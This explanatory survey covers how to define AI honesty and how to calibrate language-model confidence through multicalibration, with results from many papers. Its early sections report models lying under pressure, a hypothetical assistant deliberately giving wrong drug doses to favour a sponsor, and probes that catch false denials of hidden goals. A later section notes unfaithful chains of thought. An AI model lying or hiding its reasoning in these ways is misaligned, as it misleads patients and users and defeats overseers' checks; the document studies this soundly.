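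Another reader, discussing *Truthful AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated Donald Trump's statement that there were "no guns whatsoever" at the Capitol riot false, but Joe Biden's statement that vaccinated people "cannot spread" the coronavirus half true. Each statement could be a strict universal claim or a loose way of saying "very few", and the reader argued that PolitiFact had read only Trump's strictly. Someone replied that "whatsoever" makes the strict reading more natural, but agreed that more precise procedures would leave less room for bias. An OI audit can take a similar precaution by fixing the rule for extracting claims before anyone sees the replies.

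### Definitions based on belief

A definition of honesty has to compare a statement with a belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, with the intent that the listener accept the statement as true. It takes a model's belief to be the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie.

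The test starts with a prompt that pressures the model to say something false. The model is then asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and twice more indirectly if the question has a yes-or-no answer. Another language model extracts the claim from each reply. If the claim made under pressure (S) differs from the belief inferred from the other replies (B), the model has lied. Comparing B with the truth measures accuracy separately.

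In the dosage example, the auditor might ask neutrally for a dose and then ask for a sales leaflet on behalf of a manufacturer that prefers higher doses. If the correct dose is 250 mg, there are four possibilities:

| Belief | Statement | Pharmacist's mark | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 mg | 250 mg | Correct | Yes |
| 500 mg | 500 mg | Wrong | Yes |
| 250 mg | 500 mg | Wrong | No |
| 500 mg | 250 mg | Correct | No |

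OI does not use the first column. If the question, reply and stated confidence are the same, every test gives the same output for the sincere error in the second row as for the lie in the third. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* illustrates the problem with an imaginary chatbot in 1543 that says "Heliocentrism is false". One version of the chatbot suspects the theory is right but doesn't want to anger a clergyman, and another sincerely trusts the Pope.

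The same can happen over a whole record. Suppose one assistant knows the right dose for 120 of the 200 children and is sincerely mistaken about the other 80. A second assistant knows the right dose for 180 but deliberately gives a wrong one for 60 of those, and is sincerely mistaken about the other 20. Both give 80 wrong answers and state 60% confidence in every answer. Both pass unless some test in the class can pick out the deliberate errors. Evans and colleagues point out that a fully truthful system is almost certain to be honest. This does not hold for a system that is allowed to be wrong 40% of the time provided it states 60% confidence.

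A more accurate model is not necessarily more honest. Ren and colleagues found that, among 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to lie more under pressure (a correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty).

Belief-based definitions also have gaps. When a model's neutral answers are inconsistent, Ren and colleagues record it as having no belief and do not count its statement as a lie. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) presents a logical model of honest and dishonest speech that does not allow for a speaker who believes neither a claim nor its opposite. An assistant that makes up a dose may be such a speaker. OI still covers this case, because the invented dose is either right or wrong.

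### Whether truth is easier to check than belief

A defender of OI can reply that guarantees about the world can be checked, unlike guarantees about belief. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) offers some support by proving, within a formal model, that a supervisor who sees only a system's text cannot reliably distinguish honest answers from plausible fabrications. This limit does not apply to the pharmacist, who also has a reference book.

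But a supervisor can also get more information about the system. Mason and Anand recommend exporting the probabilities that a model gives to each word as it writes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a program on models' internal activity. The program could distinguish a model's true denial of having a hidden goal from another model's identical but false one. A supervisor can therefore partly check what a system believes, at least with access to its internals.

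These checks have a weaker basis than the pharmacist's. The procedure of Ren and colleagues would count a model as honest if it gave the same false answer under neutral questioning as under pressure. The reply is therefore largely right for drug doses, but much weaker where no reference book exists and the labels are missing or are themselves opinions.

Belief still matters even with perfect labels, because a change in incentives can affect lies and sincere errors differently. Suppose the second assistant's 60 deliberate errors all concern drugs that compete with a sponsor's products. If the sponsor starts selling more kinds of drug, the assistant may lie more often, which would make its stated 60% too high. An auditor who suspects this can add the group "drugs that compete with the sponsor's" and find the problem without any theory of belief. Without that suspicion, the auditor has a guarantee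 only for the old mix of questions and incentives. Evidence that the assistant knew the right doses would give the auditor a reason to look for such a group.

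## Multicalibrated confidence scores for language models

If an assistant's stated confidence is wrong, a developer can correct the scores without changing the assistant. A single correction for all questions is often not enough, because models err in different directions on different questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that current commercial models are overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Lowering every score would correct the average overconfidence but make the scores on the easiest tasks worse. Errors also vary by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that the confidence of LLaMA3, an open-weight model from Meta, matched its accuracy only in English.

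Detommaso and colleagues introduced multicalibration to confidence scoring for language models in 2024. Their method gets a raw score for each answer, labels a sample of answers as right or wrong, and sorts the answers into groups. It then adjusts the scores repeatedly, stopping before the adjustments start to fit noise.

### Raw scores and labels

A raw score only has to carry some information about whether an answer is right, since the later steps correct its scale. Detommaso and colleagues tried three:

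- Show the model a question and its answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read off the probabilities of the next word. If "True" has probability 0.6 and "False" has 0.2, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.
- Take the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer, known as the inverse perplexity. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 give a score of 0.66.
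- On a multiple-choice question, take the probability of the most likely option as a share of the total for all the options.

The inverse perplexity depends on wording as well as content, so a correct answer in an unusual phrasing gets a low score.

Multiple-choice benchmarks come with labels, but TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, has only lists of accepted answers. Detommaso and colleagues therefore had each model write four answers to every question and labelled each answer by how much its words overlapped with the accepted ones. They fitted the corrections on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

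### Forming groups of questions

Hospital records have columns such as age and sex that can serve as groups. A prompt is only text, so the developer has to construct the groups. A program must be able to assign a new question to its groups before anyone knows the right answer.

Detommaso and colleagues did this in two ways. In the first, they used a text encoder to turn each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar questions. They compressed each embedding to 20 numbers and fitted a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to these numbers together with the raw scores. They chose the number of clusters using a standard statistical criterion.

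The second way was to ask a language model questions about the prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics, is ambiguous, or requires at least high-school knowledge. People can understand these groups and easily add new ones, but the extra model calls take time and cost money whenever someone uses the system, and the model sometimes puts prompts in the wrong group. For most of the benchmarks, a language model also wrote the list of 23 categories, which ranged from algebra to common misconceptions.

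Clusters by topic can miss a group that cuts across topics, such as questions with several correct answers. This group matters when the confidence score is the share of repeated answers that agree. Asked to name a French city, a model may alternate between Paris, Lyon and Nice, and its confidence score will be low even though every answer is right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that as the number of correct answers rises, models become more accurate but less confident. Methods with the best calibration on single-answer questions were badly miscalibrated on a mix of single-answer and multiple-answer questions. The paper proposes a better raw score, which adds up the probabilities of several high-confidence answers. A developer could also use the yes-or-no question "could more than one answer be right?" to define a group,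 and the patching would then correct the confidence scores within it.

More groups require more labels. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, give a bound for the simple case in which groups do not overlap. Call each combination of a group and a score level a bin, and replace the scores in each bin with the observed frequency of right answers. If there are N labelled answers and at least b in every bin, then with probability 1 − α every bin's score is right to within

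ε = √(log(2N/(bα)) / (2(b − 1))) + ν

where ν limits how far errors in the labels can shift the frequencies. For an error of at most 0.1 with 20,000 labelled answers, Manggala and colleagues recommend about 500 answers per bin. That leaves room for 40 bins, or ten groups with four score levels each. Bad labels are expensive. To be within 0.15, a bin needs about 250 answers if the labels are perfect but more than 1,000 if ν is 0.1, because the label errors use up two-thirds of the tolerance.

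### Patching without fitting noise

With a few thousand labelled answers, some of the sets that the original patching algorithm corrects are tiny. Detommaso and colleagues made three changes to deal with this.

The most important one enlarges the sets. A patch covers all the answers in a group that score 0.3 or less, or all those that score 0.3 or more, instead of only those that score exactly 0.3. Perfect multicalibration means the same thing either way, because scores that are right on average up to 0.2 and up to 0.3 must also be right on average between the two, and so at each level. If some error is tolerated, the equivalence is only approximate, and levels with few answers get less protection.

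The answers in an enlarged set have different scores, so moving them all by the same amount makes less sense. The second change fits a curve:

new log odds = α + β × old log odds

The log odds of a score s are ln(s/(1 − s)). The algorithm chooses α and β to minimise the squared error within the set. For example, if α is 0 and β is below 1, the curve moves extreme scores towards 50%, which suits an overconfident model.

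The third change is early stopping. The algorithm sets aside some of the labelled answers and stops when a patch no longer lowers the Brier score on them, or when the next set to patch is too small.

Detommaso and colleagues tested the first two changes separately on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The original algorithm had a Brier score of 0.305. Larger sets alone lowered it to 0.204. The curve alone raised it to 0.342, since two adjustable numbers fit noise in a tiny set even more easily than one. All the changes together gave 0.202.

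### The first results

The experiment tested four open-weight models (StableBeluga-13B, Flan-T5-base, Bloomz-7b1 and Mistral-7B) on six question-answering benchmarks. These models are small and long surpassed, so the results are useful mainly as a starting point. The table gives averages over the four models, using the True/False score. For law and religion, which are topics in the exam benchmark MMLU, it shows the average squared gap between score and accuracy within the topic, and for the other two benchmarks, the Brier score.

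| Method | Law | Religion | TruthfulQA | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1263 | 0.0888 | 0.4762 | 0.3767 |
| Linear scaling (one curve for all answers) | 0.0096 | 0.0678 | 0.2036 | 0.1727 |
| Observed frequency at each score level | 0.0477 | 0.0330 | 0.2043 | 0.1728 |
| Original patching | 0.0422 | 0.0808 | 0.3051 | 0.1898 |
| Improved patching | 0.0085 | 0.0643 | 0.2016 | 0.1727 |

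The typical gap on law questions, found by taking square roots, fell from about 36 percentage points to 9. But linear scaling, which uses the same kind of curve without any groups, reduced it to 10. The two methods differed by 0.002 on TruthfulQA. Improved patching had a lower error than linear scaling in all 16 MMLU topics, but the difference never exceeded the spread among the four models. Its advantage therefore looks real but small. Replacing each score with the observed frequency at its level gave the lowest error in four topics, including religion.

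Linear scaling did so well because most of the error was common to all groups, and a single curve can remove such an error. On TruthfulQA, the raw scores were much worse than scoring every answer 0.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.25.

A correction can do little with a raw score that hardly separates right answers from wrong ones, as the results on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, suggest. If a score above one half counts as a prediction that the answer is right, every method in the table except the raw score and original patching predicted correctly in exactly 77.79% of cases. The most likely explanation is that none of their scores exceeded one half and the models got about 22% of the problems right. A constant score of 0.22 would then have a Brier score of 0.173, which equals the best result in the table.

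Manggala and colleagues found a larger benefit from groups. They used a tree to split the embedding space into regions of similar questions and answers. In their best method, each region gets its own correction curve, but the curves for regions with little data also draw on the overall curve. With one of two prompts for eliciting confidence from Mistral on MMLU, the average gap between score and accuracy within regions was 0.53 for the raw scores, 0.25 after Platt scaling (a standard correction with a single curve) and 0.16 with their method. This was an easier test for the group method, because the error was measured on the same regions the method had corrected. Detommaso and colleagues, by contrast, let a model sort the MMLU questions but measured the errors on the benchmark's own topics.

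### Groups from the model's reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) uses this text to form groups.

One of their examples shows that scores corrected by topic can still be miscalibrated for groups of answers within a topic. The researchers had corrected the scores of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, by topic on MMLU. Among answers about computer security with scores between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were right, so the scores looked well calibrated. But only 50.0% were right when the reasoning had presented several answers as plausible, compared with 90.6% of the other 53 answers. The percentages imply that the first group had 34 answers, so the sample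 is small, and the researchers chose it as an illustration. Replacing the scores with 50.0% and 90.6% would lower the Brier score for these 87 answers from about 0.19 to 0.15.

To build the groups, a larger model, Google's Gemma4-31B, read each chain of thought and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it. It did not see the original question separately, the correct answer or the raw score. The questions included whether the text:

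- expresses uncertainty about the answer or about a fact needed to choose it (yes for 7,723 of 14,609 test answers)
- treats at least two answers as plausible and gives some reason for each (6,566)
- retracts or revises an earlier claim (3,940)
- checks a key step independently (2,414)
- states high confidence (420)

Fedorova and colleagues also clustered each benchmark's questions into 27 to 42 topic groups. They then ran the original patching algorithm on the same True/False scores with different sets of groups. The benchmarks were MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA, and PopQA, a set of short factual questions. The table gives Brier scores on held-out questions. The second column is calculated from Qwen3-8B's accuracy on each benchmark, which ranged from 83% on MMLU to 21% on PopQA.

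| Benchmark | Constant score | Raw score | No groups | Topics | Reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.139 | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.186 | 0.359 | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | 0.236 | 0.294 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.163 |
| PopQA | 0.166 | 0.382 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the Brier score by 4.5% (PopQA) to 15.0% (MMLU-Pro). On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, ordinary correction without groups barely beat a constant score, so the raw score contained very little information about which answers were right. Nearly all the useful information came from the groups, and on three of the four benchmarks the reasoning groups contributed more than the topics.

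This gain did not consistently come with worse calibration by topic. On PopQA, the average squared gap in the worst topic was 0.436 after correction without groups, 0.090 with topic groups and 0.096 with both topic and reasoning groups. Reasoning groups alone reduced it to 0.192 without using any information about topics. This seems to be because the same error recurs across subjects. Among answers with raw scores above 90%, ordinary correction left scores too high when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low when it did not. This was true in all six MMLU topics that Fedorova and colleagues display, so one patch for "expresses uncertainty" helps in many topics at once.

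Some of the improvement depends on the quality of the labelling model. When Qwen3-8B labelled its own reasoning, using both kinds of group beat using topics alone by roughly 5 to 9%. The even smaller Qwen3-4B still produced a gain on every benchmark. So did a version with no labelling model, which formed groups from the length of the reasoning and the density of phrases such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think". On MMLU this version had a Brier score of 0.118, against 0.127 for topics alone. The advantage also remained when the improved patching algorithm from 2024 replaced the original.

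The method can also predict outcomes other than correctness. Fedorova and colleagues applied it to BeaverTails, a set of requests and responses that people labelled as safe or unsafe, with Qwen3-8B judging the responses. Adding five questions about safety reasoning, such as whether the text describes a concrete way the response could cause harm, lowered the Brier score from 0.107 with topics alone to 0.102. But the squared gap in the worst topic rose from 0.068 to 0.106, so the scores got worse for some kinds of request even though they improved overall.

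### Why the reasoning need not be faithful

A chain of thought is faithful if it gives the real reasons for the model's answer, but it often doesn't. Models can leave out a hint that changed their answer, or write a justification for a conclusion they would have reached without it.

The method still works despite this because it uses the text as evidence about errors, without assuming that what the text says is true. Suppose a model often writes that it has checked its result when it hasn't, and 60% of the answers containing this claim are right. The patch moves their scores to 60%, whether or not the model checked them. If a model's weakest answers sounded unusually confident, a question that identified this tone would also define a useful group. The method needs only consistent labels and errors that differ between answers labeled "yes" and those labeled "no".

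Fedorova and colleagues add that nobody trains the model on the corrected scores, so the procedure gives it no incentive to write its reasoning differently. Rewarding the model for high scores would remove this protection. Retraining it for any other purpose could also change how the text relates to the errors, and the developer would then need to refit the patches on new labelled answers.

They could instead have shown the reasoning to the model that produces the raw score. They preferred groups because the patches keep the scores calibrated by topic and the same procedure can correct any existing score.

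### When an extra group does harm

Every patch lowers the Brier score on the data that it is fitted to, so it may seem that adding groups can only help. Fedorova and colleagues give a counterexample with three equally common kinds of answer:

| Kind | True frequency | Raw score | Patched with group {A, B} | Patched with {A, B} and "all answers" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
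| B | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With only the group {A, B}, the algorithm corrects A and B exactly and leaves C unchanged. If "all answers" is also a group, the largest available correction moves A and C together from 0.2 to 0.8, which is also B's score. All three kinds then have the same score and their errors mostly cancel, so the algorithm stops. The mean squared distance from the true frequencies is 0.24, compared with 0.05 without the extra group. The example uses a loose tolerance of 0.2, but a tolerance of 0.01 would still give all three the same score, 0.53.

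The algorithm always takes the largest immediate improvement, which can merge answers that no remaining group can separate. Fedorova and colleagues prove that an extra group can help only if it offers a larger correction than the existing groups at some step, or still fails after they all pass. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee an improvement, so a developer has to check each new set of groups on held-out answers.

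### Claims in long texts

A biography contains dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, so a single score for the whole text is not very informative. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) had two older models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, write biographies of 8,541 people who feature in Google search queries. A language model split the texts into separate claims and checked them. Liu and Wu grouped the people by facts from Wikidata, such as sex, used singly and in pairs, which gave 77 overlapping groups.

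One raw score for a claim was the share of newly written biographies of the same person that repeated it. For Llama 2, Platt scaling reduced the average squared gap between this score and accuracy from 0.323 to 0.0002, a typical error of about 1.5 percentage points. In the worst group, however, the squared gap was still 0.058, a typical error of about 24 points, which the overall figure does not show.

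Patching by group lowered the worst group's typical error to about 12 points. Adding a term for each group to the logistic regression behind Platt scaling lowered it to 8. This method guarantees only multiaccuracy, yet it had the smallest worst-group error for both models and all three raw scores that Liu and Wu tried. It also improved the overall Brier score, from 0.152 to 0.143 in this case. Unlike in the first experiment on short answers, a single curve was clearly not enough.

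As with the two basements, calibrated scores for single claims do not give the probability that a whole biography is free of errors. Liu and Wu therefore used conformal prediction, deleting every claim that scored below a threshold. They set the threshold on labelled biographies so that, for example, 90% of the shortened texts contained no false claim. A single threshold for all groups met the target over the whole dataset but missed it by up to about 10 percentage points in the average group. Group-dependent thresholds reduced this error for both models and every raw score, but the improvement was smaller than the one that group corrections had made to calibration.

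### Computer code

Code is easier to label than biographies, because developers can run it against tests. *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) studies three open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-Coder-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on three benchmarks. One benchmark covers 20 programming languages and another covers 40. The third, LiveCodeBench, uses recent problems, whose solutions are less likely to be in the models' training data.

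The raw score was the inverse perplexity of the whole output, the code alone, or the last part of the output. The groups were based on problem complexity, code length, prompt length and programming language. A request for a simple sorting function and one for an encryption scheme can therefore get different corrections even if their raw scores are the same.

Campos and colleagues measured the results with a skill score, which is 0 for a constant forecast at the overall frequency and 1 for a perfect one:

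skill = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of the constant forecast)

The reported gains in Brier skill score are as high as 1.03 over the raw confidence scores and 0.37 over ordinary calibration. Skill cannot exceed 1, so a gain of 1.03 means that the raw scores had negative skill and did worse than a constant forecast. The 0.37 is more informative because it measures what the groups added to a correction that any developer could already make. It corresponds to a fall in the Brier score equal to 37% of the constant forecast's score.

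A group can also be a single user. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* used 24 million interactions with code editors to compare a model's confidence scores with whether programmers accepted its suggestions. A single Platt-scaling curve did not consistently make the scores more useful, but correcting them separately for each user could help those with enough recorded interactions.

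## Gains over ordinary calibration and transfer to new settings

Correcting scores by group requires groups, labels and upkeep, while Platt scaling requires only two numbers that a developer fits once. In the first experiments on language models, a single curve did nearly as well as correcting by group. *When Is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* by Hansen, Devic, Nakkiran and Sharan (2024), a large comparison from the same year, was no more encouraging. It judged each method by its worst calibration error across fewer than 15 groups, based on attributes such as race, gender and age. *MCGRAD* by Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) cites two of its conclusions and reports results that contradict both. The first is that isotonic regression, which ignores groups, was often competitive with algorithms built for multicalibration, and the second is that practitioners might have to give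 up some accuracy to get multicalibration.

### Correction without a list of groups

The MCGrad paper, written mostly by Meta employees, gives three reasons why companies had hardly used multicalibration. Engineers had to define every group, such as "adults in the US", and many could not say which groups mattered. The algorithms slowed down as the number of groups grew. They could also make a model less accurate, a risk engineers would not take.

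MCGrad needs only the names of the relevant features, such as age and country. It relies on gradient boosting, a standard technique that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left behind. Each round has four steps:

1. Add the current score to each case's features.
2. Train boosted trees on these inputs to correct the score.
3. Multiply the corrected log odds by a constant close to 1. Trees are bad at this kind of stretching, so doing it directly saves many of them.
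4. Measure the log loss, the average of −log(probability given to what happened), on held-out cases. If it has stopped falling, keep the previous scores. Otherwise start another round.

A branch of a tree can pick out cases such as "under 30, in Brazil, with a score between 0.6 and 0.7", so fitting the trees identifies the groups and score levels that need correcting. As with patching, one correction can create errors elsewhere, so one round is rarely enough. On four large census datasets, the best number of rounds was between 20 and 35.

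The trees can overfit when scores are very low or very high. For example, the event may by chance never occur among the lowest-scored cases in the training data, and the trees would then push those scores to zero. MCGrad therefore splits off a set of cases only if the sum of p(1 − p) over the set, where p is a case's score, is at least 20. That requires 80 cases at a score of 0.5 but about 2,000 at a score of 0.01.

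### Public data and production

To measure the results, Tax and colleagues sorted the cases in each group by score and found the range of scores with the largest gap between the actual and predicted numbers of events. They divided this gap by what chance would typically produce if the scores were right, and took the largest value over all groups. This value measures how strong the evidence of miscalibration is, so the same percentage error counts for more in a bigger dataset. The table gives the average reduction, starting from a logistic regression, on 11 public datasets covering subjects such as income, credit and health.

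| Method | Many automatically generated groups | Short hand-written list |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| One round of boosting on listed groups | 12% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |
| Original patching | 1% | 36% |

MCGrad did slightly better than the other two group methods on the groups in the hand-written list, even though they used the list and it did not. Its main advantage is on groups missing from the list.

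These averages probably overstate MCGrad's benefit. A logistic regression cannot capture how features combine unless someone adds the combinations by hand, so boosted trees trained on the same features would often predict better even without the goal of calibrating within groups. Some of MCGrad's 10% average reduction in log loss may therefore come from improving a weak model.

The tests on Looper, one of Meta's platforms for training models, avoid this problem. All 27 models there were already boosted trees with Platt scaling, and Meta compared each with an MCGrad version on live traffic. The MCGrad version was significantly better in 24 cases, and in those it replaced the original. Meta still had Brier scores for three of the models, and these improved by 0.5%, 1.6% and 7.2%.

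On a second platform, MCGrad lowered the log loss of 89% of 120 models, with a median change of 1.4%, and roughly halved the typical model's calibration error. Those models had no calibration step before, so Platt scaling might have achieved much of this improvement. The production evidence that group correction beats ordinary calibration therefore comes from 27 models, tested by the company that developed the method. MCGrad also runs quickly, taking about 20 microseconds per prediction with 1,000 groups, compared with about 5,000 for original patching.

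### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge others by asking it which of two answers a person would prefer. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, answers from their own model family, and whichever answer comes first (or, for some judges, second). *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each of these biases as miscalibration within a group. For example, if the judge gives the first answer an 80% chance of winning when it is the longer one, but people prefer it in only 60% of those comparisons, the length bias is 20 percentage points.

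The paper's method, CaLLM, turns both answers into embeddings, subtracts one from the other and compresses the difference to at most 32 numbers. MCGrad receives these numbers and the judge's score, but no list of biases. The judge in the main experiments was Muse-Glimmer-30B, a recent open-weight model from Meta. On PKU, a benchmark of safety-related prompts, the worst-group error fell from 22% to 6% for length and from 12% to 3% for position. CaLLM had a lower error than Platt scaling in all 14 combinations of benchmark and bias across the five benchmarks.

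The next table gives the log loss. "Patching by cluster" is the improved patching algorithm of Detommaso and colleagues, with clusters of similar comparisons as its groups.

| Benchmark | Comparisons | Raw score | Platt scaling | Patching by cluster | CaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Arena | 53,800 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| PPE | 10,200 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
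| RewardBench | 3,000 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Predicting 50% for every comparison would give a log loss of 0.69, and the raw scores did worse than that on three benchmarks. After Platt scaling, they no longer did worse. Patching by cluster gave almost no further improvement, probably because similar comparisons end up in the same cluster regardless of whether the first or second answer is longer.

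CaLLM's further gain could have two sources. It removes biases, but it can also learn directly what people like, because the embeddings contain information about the answers themselves and it trains on tens of thousands of labelled comparisons. A baseline trained on the embeddings alone would have shown how much each source contributes, but none was included.

Correcting the scores also changed some verdicts and raised accuracy, which in most cases means agreement with a human vote, by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Multicalibration gives a reason to expect this. Suppose the judge originally preferred the second answer in 100 comparisons, and the corrected scores give the first answer a 60% chance of being the correct choice in each. If the scores are right for this group, 60 of the new verdicts are correct, up from 40. With approximate multicalibration, the gain is guaranteed only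 when the new scores are far enough from 50% to outweigh the tolerated error.

### Biases that the representation does not reveal

CaLLM can correct only what it can detect in the embeddings, and the paper proves a bound on the bias that remains. Let g be a group, such as "the first answer is longer", and let B be a range of scores. Then

remaining bias ≤ (tolerance + Pr[B] × (λφ + χψ)) / Pr[g and B]

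Here λ is the typical size of the part of the judge's error that cannot be predicted from the embeddings, and φ is the same quantity for group membership. In the other product, χ bounds the remaining error that can be predicted from the embeddings, and ψ measures how badly the method's functions approximate the predictable part of group membership. The tolerance is the error that approximate multicalibration allows.

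The hidden part does little harm if either λ or φ is small, because the two are multiplied. The embeddings need not show which answer is longer, as long as they show where the judge goes wrong. This seems to be the case for position on PKU. CaLLM removed most of the position bias, even though a program using the embeddings and the judge's score could guess the position group no better than chance (50%).

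When both are large, no method that uses only the embeddings can remove the bias. Suppose the first answer is longer in half of the comparisons, and people prefer it 70% of the time in those and 30% of the time in the rest. If the embeddings are the same for every comparison, a score of 50% is perfectly calibrated with respect to every function of the embeddings, but it is wrong by 20 points in each half. Here λ is 0.2 and φ is 0.5, so the bound is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which equals the actual bias. The paper proves that the term λφ is unavoidable in general.

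Including the group label in the method's inputs removes both products from the bound. Adding labels for position, length and model family cut the remaining length error on PKU from 5.6% to 2.8%. It made little difference for model family, which could already be predicted almost perfectly from the embeddings. Because MCGrad finds groups on its own, users can stop maintaining long lists of them, but they should still add labels for known biases to the inputs.

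### Reweighted populations

These gains apply to new cases from the same source as the training data. Multicalibration also gives some protection when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the hospital's dosage assistant moves to a clinic where 80% of the questions concern children, instead of 20%. It still gets 97.5% of adult doses and 60% of children's doses right, so 67.5% of its answers at the clinic are correct. A score of 90% for every answer was calibrated at the hospital but is far too high at the clinic. Separate scores of 97.5% for adult doses and 60% for children's doses remain calibrated.

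In general, let w(x) be how much more common case x is in the new population than in the old one. If the chance of a correct answer in each case stays the same, then

new average of (y − p) = old average of w(x) × (y − p)

At the clinic, w is 0.25 for adults and 4 for children, so the right-hand side is 0.25 times the adults' weighted error plus 4 times the children's. If multicalibration keeps both below ε, the error at the clinic is at most 4.25ε. The same calculation works at each score level, so both the average and calibration carry over. A large shift loosens the guarantee because it multiplies errors in groups that used to be rare.

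Kim, Kern and colleagues called this property universal adaptability in 2022. The developer does not need to know w in advance, whereas the usual alternative, propensity scoring, estimates w separately for each new population and so requires data from each one. Ye and Li extended the theory in 2026 to weaker assumptions and to training data from several sources. They also showed that boosting produces a predictor that is calibrated on everything its corrections can add up to, which may be a much richer class than the groups or rules it started with. The guarantee carries over to a new population if w lies close to that class.

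Multicalibration's guarantee for new settings fails if the chance of a correct answer changes for the same kind of case. If the reference book lowers a recommended dose, the assistant's old answer becomes wrong for the same patients, and reweighting past records can't reflect that change. In some of Meta's deployments, old and new data matched poorly. In one round of tests, the worst tenth of models had a calibration error at least 26% higher with MCGrad than without it. When Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse, they mostly found engineers' mistakes, such as using training and test data from clearly different populations.

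### Judges in new domains

When a language model is moved to a new kind of task, the old and new data may have no overlap, which reweighting requires. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had 13 language models judge the probability that an answer was correct in eight domains, including school mathematics, computer code and summaries. They fitted a correction on one domain and applied it to another, 1,176 times. A simple classifier using only the words of the questions could nearly always tell the old domain from the new one. Weighting the old data to resemble the new therefore changed nothing, although the same method worked well in a simulation where the two populations overlapped.

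The tests used ordinary corrections with a single curve, not multicalibration. But the theory of universal adaptability assumes the same overlap, so group corrections based on similar features would have had no guarantee either.

The main results cover 448 transfers with eight small judges. Temperature scaling, which divides all log odds by one number, is an even simpler correction than Platt scaling.

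| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from one other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling from one other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling from all seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling from 16 labels in the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

The raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.414. The best correction lowered this to about 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant score of 50% gets. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making overconfident judges less extreme.

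For better judges, a correction fitted on another domain was worse than no correction. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, Platt scaling fitted on another domain raised the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain lowered it by 0.052. That is one judge and only 40 questions per domain, but four mid-sized judges showed the same pattern. Labelling 16 answers takes little effort, so a developer who moves a judge to a new task should probably do that before trying more complex methods.

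The difference in accuracy between two domains was a poor predictor of how badly Platt scaling transferred between them. The correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

### Other languages and other wordings

A single curve also works badly when the language changes. *Beyond the Final Layer* covers eight model families and more than 100 languages. On translated exam questions, the average gap between LLaMA3's confidence and its accuracy was 4.6 percentage points in English and 23.1 in other languages. For Qwen3, which was trained on 119 languages, the gap varied much less across languages.

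Fitting one temperature for all languages reduced the average gap from 24.4 to 15.4 points for Aya, a multilingual model that is overconfident in every language. For LLaMA3, the gap rose from 22.4 to 23.4. Correcting each language separately reduced the gaps to 3.5 points for Aya and 3.1 for LLaMA3. Part of this gain came from taking the confidence from the model's intermediate layers instead of its last one. The method needs labelled answers in every language, so it cannot correct a language that the developer has not sampled.

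Small changes in wording do less damage. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, phrased the instructions in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared ten kinds of confidence score on 11 language models. On a set of science questions, the typical spread across wordings was 1 percentage point for confidence stated in words, 5 for the True/False score and 11 for the least stable method. A spread of 5 points can still move an answer to a different score level, where a different patch applies. The test was also mild, because the questions never changed and the comparison left out wordings that led to a different answer.

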